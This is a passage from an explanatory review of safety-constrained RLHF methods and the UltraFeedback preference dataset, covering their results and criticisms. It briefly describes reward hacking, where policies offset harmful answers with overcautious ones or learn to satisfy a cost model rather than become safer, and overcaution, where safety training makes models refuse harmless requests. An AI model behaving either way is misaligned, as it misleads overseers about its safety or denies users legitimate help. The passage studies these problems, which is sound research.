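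The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it replaces a limit on the cost of every answer with a limit on the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −1.7, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the clearly harmful answer. These answers would fail the stricter limit of −3, but nine answers at −5 and one at +10 would pass, with an average of −3.5. The policy can therefore offset a harmful answer with extremely cautious answers elsewhere.

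Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started from a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and found that training with an average limit made it no safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so safe answers count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. In the first example above, the average becomes +1 and the penalty stays active. On safe answers, RePO trains the model only for helpfulness. The weight on harm can rise to a set maximum but never falls.

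On Alpaca-7B, 96.1% of RePO's answers had a cost of zero or less, compared with 90.6% for Safe RLHF. That cost model had also guided the training, so GPT-4's judgements are better evidence. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72.0% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 51.2% for Safe RLHF and 23.7% for the original model. The reward model also scored RePO's answers as slightly more helpful than the original model's. These results are good evidence that averaging lets avoidable harm through. The gap between the cost model's and GPT-4's ratings also suggests that both methods partly train models to score well on the cost model rather than to be safer.

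Other replies keep the limit on average cost and address different weaknesses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, observe that a policy can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck. They train against a deliberately high estimate of the average cost, then test the finished model on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. The chance of accepting a model that breaks the limit is at most a level set in advance, such as 10%, as long as users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned one that broke the limit.

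This guarantee covers the average cost, so an accepted model can still produce harmful answers. The team also left the safety-label terms out of its cost model's loss, so nothing ties a cost of zero to the border between safe and unsafe. This makes a statistical guarantee that the average is below zero less meaningful.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. For example, if rewards stay between -10 and 10, a penalty weight of 20 keeps the best policy's average cost at most 0.5 above the limit. However, the paper describes the method as enforcing safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", so safe responses can still offset harmful ones in the average.

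Pandit and colleagues also criticise Peking's cost model. They argue that because six answers to one prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, the rankings can outweigh the labels and lead the model to give safe answers a positive cost. Their argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison, so the labels' influence grows along with that of the rankings.

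In their experiments, Peking's cost model often gave high costs to harmless answers containing words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". It marked only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers as safe, although human experts had judged at least 714 of them safe. Such a large error is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues, where the Peking cost model rated about nine in ten Safe RLHF answers safe on other prompts. Still, a cost model that reacts to single words would push a policy towards avoiding sensitive subjects.

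### Safety limits without PPO

Later researchers have also tried to apply a safety limit without the heavy computation of PPO. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$. The limit still applies to the average cost, so individual answers can exceed it. Because the average falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, a simple search on a small set of prompts is enough to find the $\lambda$ that meets the limit.

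Under fairly mild conditions, the best policy for a given limit on average cost is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight. Safe RLHF's advantage over the fixed weights in Peking's experiment must therefore come from finding a good weight and from varying it during training. A finer search around 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap.

Chittepu and colleagues compared their approach with several others on Llama-3.2-3B, a much newer model than Alpaca-7B, and Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for Peking's reward and cost models. The GPT ratings seem to mix the two qualities, much as a single human label does. This weakens the many comparisons in this field that rely on GPT judges, though in Peking's Elo tests both qualities improved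 in the ratings of GPT-4 and of human judges.

Another approach, SafeDPO (2025), applies safety labels to DPO. It swaps the two answers in a preference pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on Peking's PKU-SafeRLHF preference data. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Their method, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, largely avoided both problems. Peking's main experiments did not measure refusals of harmless requests separately, so they do not show how much Safe RLHF has this problem.

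### Limits and the extension to images

The Peking researchers acknowledge several other limits. Safe RLHF handles only single questions and answers, so it does not cover harm that develops over a longer conversation. The crowdworkers came from similar cultural backgrounds, and people elsewhere might judge categories such as controversial politics differently. The 14 categories may also miss some kinds of harm. Anyone could use the published data in reverse to train a harmful model, a risk the group accepted to make the work reproducible.

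Some of the same researchers later extended the method to models that read images. For *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built BeaverTails-V, a dataset with 20 narrower categories of harm and three levels of severity. Images can make a request more dangerous than its text suggests. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time with the text alone and 27.6% with the images included. The team found Lagrangian training highly unstable in this setting and added a bound to stabilize it. They report that safety then improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

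## GPT-4 as the annotator: UltraFeedback

Fudan and Peking paid people to compare answers, which limited how much data they could collect. The Tsinghua group gave this work to GPT-4.

AI feedback predates UltraFeedback, beginning with Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Google's 2023 paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) compared AI labels with human ones, and Cui and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI feedback can work better on some specific tasks. AI feedback is also cheaper. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the Google team's estimate of about $0.67 per human preference label, whereas GPT-4o can write a reference answer for scoring for about half a cent.

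UltraFeedback has a wider scope than either project. It covers general conversation and uses GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and accuracy, which Anthropic had left to people.

### Building the dataset

The group drew its 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. It took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which language models largely wrote. To cover truthfulness, it added every question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of traditional language-processing tasks.

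UltraFeedback picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each instruction. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard down to weak models such as Alpaca-7B, and included several sizes of the same model family. If only strong models wrote in a certain style, a reward model could learn to recognise the style instead of the quality. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters write in a similar style but differ in ability, which makes this shortcut less reliable. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to be truthful, to vary the answers further.

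GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness meant factual accuracy, while honesty covered whether the answer expressed uncertainty where it should. To make the ratings more consistent, the group described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers together and required a reason for every rating. In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued one answer at a time, suggested improvements and gave an overall score out of 10.

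### From four ratings to one preference pair

Suppose GPT-4 gives four answers the following invented scores.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average rating | Overall score from critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 |

The average ratings give six comparisons: A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The group trained its reward model, UltraRM, on all such pairs, 340,025 in total. Six pairs per instruction would make about 384,000, and the missing ones are presumably ties. The loss also takes account of how far apart the ratings are:

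$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the difference between GPT-4's ratings. If UltraRM scores the better answer one point higher, the loss is 0.37 with a margin of 0.2 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly unequal answers further apart. Fudan's second report applied the same idea to pairs with a strong preference.

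DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected answer, and most later users have kept just one such pair per instruction. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the best-known "binarised" version, which has about 61,100 training pairs. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

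With the average ratings in the table, A is chosen, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being rejected. The pair doesn't show that D was much worse than B. With the overall scores, B is chosen, and a third of the time A is rejected, which reverses the preference. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. An answer rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.0 and beats one rated 4, 4, 4 and 3.

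### How UltraRM and the chat model performed

Cui and colleagues published the final version of their results at ICML in 2024. Across four sets of human preferences, UltraRM picked the human-preferred answer an average of 71.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for Fudan's MOSS reward model. The comparison is uneven because UltraRM started from a larger and newer model and had also trained on about 410,000 human preferences from the same sources as three of the four test sets.

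A more informative result comes from a version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's labels, which averaged 66.8%, while the best open competitor with results on all four sets averaged 60.1%. Neither version of UltraRM had trained on the fourth set, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. The GPT-4-only version scored 65.1% there and the full UltraRM scored 65.2%, so the human data added almost nothing on unfamiliar material.

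The group then used UltraRM to improve the answers of its own chat model, UltraLM-13B, without further training. In best-of-16 sampling, the model writes 16 answers and UltraRM picks one. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, UltraLM-13B's win rate rose from 76.53% to 84.64% when UltraRM chose between two answers, and to 91.54% when it chose among 16.

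PPO builds the improvement into the model, so the model needs to write only one answer. PPO raised the average win rate on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%, slightly above the 67.7% of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by only about one point, so PPO had mostly changed how the model answered and added little to what it knew.

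### When GPT-4 is both annotator and judge

GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraRM, UltraRM guided the chat model, and GPT-4 then judged the result. The win rates are good evidence that the model learned to give answers GPT-4 prefers. If GPT-4 has a bias, for example towards long answers, training can reproduce it and the evaluation will reward it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can be biased by an answer's length, style and position. They argue that UltraRM does not simply reward length, but they point to only one case in which it preferred a shorter answer, which is far too little evidence.

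The comparison with human judges is a better check. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random guesses would agree about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote in 68.6% of cases. It could therefore replace one student about as well as another student could, though this is a low standard because the students often disagreed on such comparisons.

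The students' votes also broadly confirmed the improved models' results. On 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, they gave the models an average win rate of 64.3%, against 67.3% from GPT-4 and 76.1% from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 and the students differed more on individual benchmarks. On UltraChat questions, GPT-4 gave the models a win rate of 61.0% and the students gave 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct GPT-4 gave 57.1% and the students 68.1%. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since there were fewer than 100 pairs per benchmark on average.

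GPT-4 also rated UltraCM's critiques, giving them an average of 5.92 out of 7, close to ChatGPT's 6.17 and above the next-best open model's 5.41. The group had no human ratings to compare with these scores.

### Zephyr, Notus and Tülu 2

Other developers soon trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. Hugging Face used the binarised version to train Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on one from the French company Mistral. Zephyr won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, close to the 92.7% won by the Llama 2 chat model ten times its size.

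Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, then examined the data behind Zephyr. Its staff sorted the examples by score and found answers that had harsh critiques but an overall score of 10, the highest possible. They traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the Tsinghua group. Zephyr's data relied on these overall scores, so some of its "chosen" answers were bad.

Argilla built a new binarised version from the average of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half the pairs. The faulty scores can explain only a small share of these changes, so most must come from ordinary disagreement between GPT-4's two ways of scoring.

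Argilla trained a model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and the new pairs. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval, slightly more than Zephyr, and 7.30 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, slightly less than Zephyr's 7.34. So replacing half the chosen answers made surprisingly little difference. Many of the old and new choices may have been about equally good, and these benchmarks may not detect small improvements.

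Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also noticed that UltraFeedback includes the questions from TruthfulQA, which developers use to test their models. The Tsinghua group had included these questions deliberately, though it had removed 48 instructions that overlapped with its own three chat benchmarks and advised others to check for overlaps with their tests. Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA scores of both Zephyr and Notus were probably unreliable. It later released a version of the dataset without these questions, which Hugging Face's *Preference datasets for DPO* lists alongside the earlier one.

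The Allen Institute used UltraFeedback for its Tülu 2 models. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained with DPO, reached 95.3% on AlpacaEval, just above GPT-4's 95.0%. Few people would have called it a better assistant than GPT-4, so by then the benchmark was a poor way to tell the best models apart.

### Why the data worked

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, made a careful early comparison of preference datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 datasets separately and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The following table shows selected results, with averages across six categories of skill.

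| Training data | Examples | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Anthropic's human preferences | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer (human ratings by aspect) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of four ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

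UltraFeedback ranked first among the datasets compared, with a third as many examples as Nectar. Training on it mainly improved truthfulness and instruction-following, while factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset.

Ivison and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its separate ratings for each aspect. HelpSteer supports this view, since it also has separate ratings and nearly matched an Anthropic dataset 17 times its size. But UltraFeedback would have come first even with its overall scores, and switching to the average of the four ratings added only 0.7 points. Cui and colleagues had found a similarly modest difference, with UltraRM's average accuracy falling from 71.0% to 69.9% when they used the overall scores. Separate ratings therefore explain a small part of UltraFeedback's lead. The variety of its instructions and answers probably matters more, although Ivison and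 colleagues' experiment did not isolate that effect.

The choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. With UltraFeedback as the training data, PPO scored 62.2 and DPO 61.0, and across five datasets PPO averaged 0.7 points higher. Xu and colleagues also found that well-tuned PPO does better, though the difference here is small. Better reward models did not reliably improve the chat model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a larger mixture of data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, against 61.0 for one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but using it in PPO produced a slightly worse chat model.

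### What the labels leave out

The Tsinghua group did not deliberately include safety conversations in UltraFeedback, and it warned that models trained on the dataset could still produce toxic or unethical answers. None of the four ratings measures harm, so a dangerous answer can score highly if it is accurate and complete.

*Helpful or Safe?*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested which values the binarised labels reflect by rescoring 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, a safety scorer trained on Peking University's BeaverTails data, did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The researchers conclude that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal measure of quality.

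That conclusion is reasonable, but 45.2% of 500 pairs is only just distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.033$). The labels seem nearly unrelated to safety, with at most a slight tendency to favour the less safe answer. Nobody asked GPT-4 to rate safety, so its labels probably reflect little judgement about this trade-off. In the tests by Ivison and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed Tülu 2's safety score, from 91.8 to 91.9. The data apparently did not make an already fairly safe model less safe, but developers need another source of safety training.

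### Quality and use since 2025

Newer datasets have overtaken UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues compared five open datasets by training the same models on each. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, UltraFeedback raised the average score from 50.1 to 51.4. TuluDPO, a much larger collection that the Allen Institute built for Tülu 3 using UltraFeedback's method, raised it to 54.0.

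The same study checked the labels with a separate reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of UltraFeedback's pairs. TuluDPO and two other general datasets had similar rates. OpenAI's human labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so this disagreement does not mean that UltraFeedback is unusually noisy. But some of its labels are plainly wrong. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the task was to give only the name of the person who sings a song in the film *Overboard*. The answer that gave just the correct name, LaVern Baker, received an average rating of 2.75, while one that named Cher received 3.25.

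Part of the weakness comes from how the usual rule forms pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 newer models answer the UltraFeedback instructions and compared ways of choosing two answers for each. The original dataset raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks by 3.7 points. Applying UltraFeedback's rule to the new answers raised it by 3.6 points, so better answers alone did not help. One of the team's own rules, which pairs an answer likely to be very good with one likely to be poor, raised it by 12.7. Most of the extra gain came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, a revised version of AlpacaEval. The original pairs remained competitive for training reward models.

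Lee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pairs. They found that the most useful third of UltraFeedback consisted of instructions whose four answers were all good and similar in quality. The two results may be compatible, because both selections favour good chosen answers. A wide spread in the original data can also mean that even the best answer was mediocre. Lee and colleagues report that training on this third can match or beat training on the full dataset, but when they repeated an experiment with three random seeds, the full dataset did better on four of five measures.

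UltraFeedback's stored answers, most of them from 2023 models, also help some models more than others. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues relabelled these answers with a separate preference model and compared them with answers written by the model being trained. Zephyr's SFT model rose from 8.1% to 20.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback's answers, but only to 13.7% with its own. The stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own answers, rising from 24.6% to 34.0%, compared with 27.7% using UltraFeedback's. Zephyr did best, at 33.3%, when it trained on UltraFeedback's answers first and its own afterwards.

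Some developers no longer use a judge. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute paired answers from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs work well for DPO but produce poor reward models.

UltraFeedback remains a common choice for experiments. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *MAPES* (November 2026) starts from the binarised version but filters it heavily. It removes pairs with missing ratings, very long texts or a higher overall score for the rejected answer, which leaves 43,080. It then selects equal numbers of pairs for each of GPT-4's four aspects, leaving 21,828 for training.
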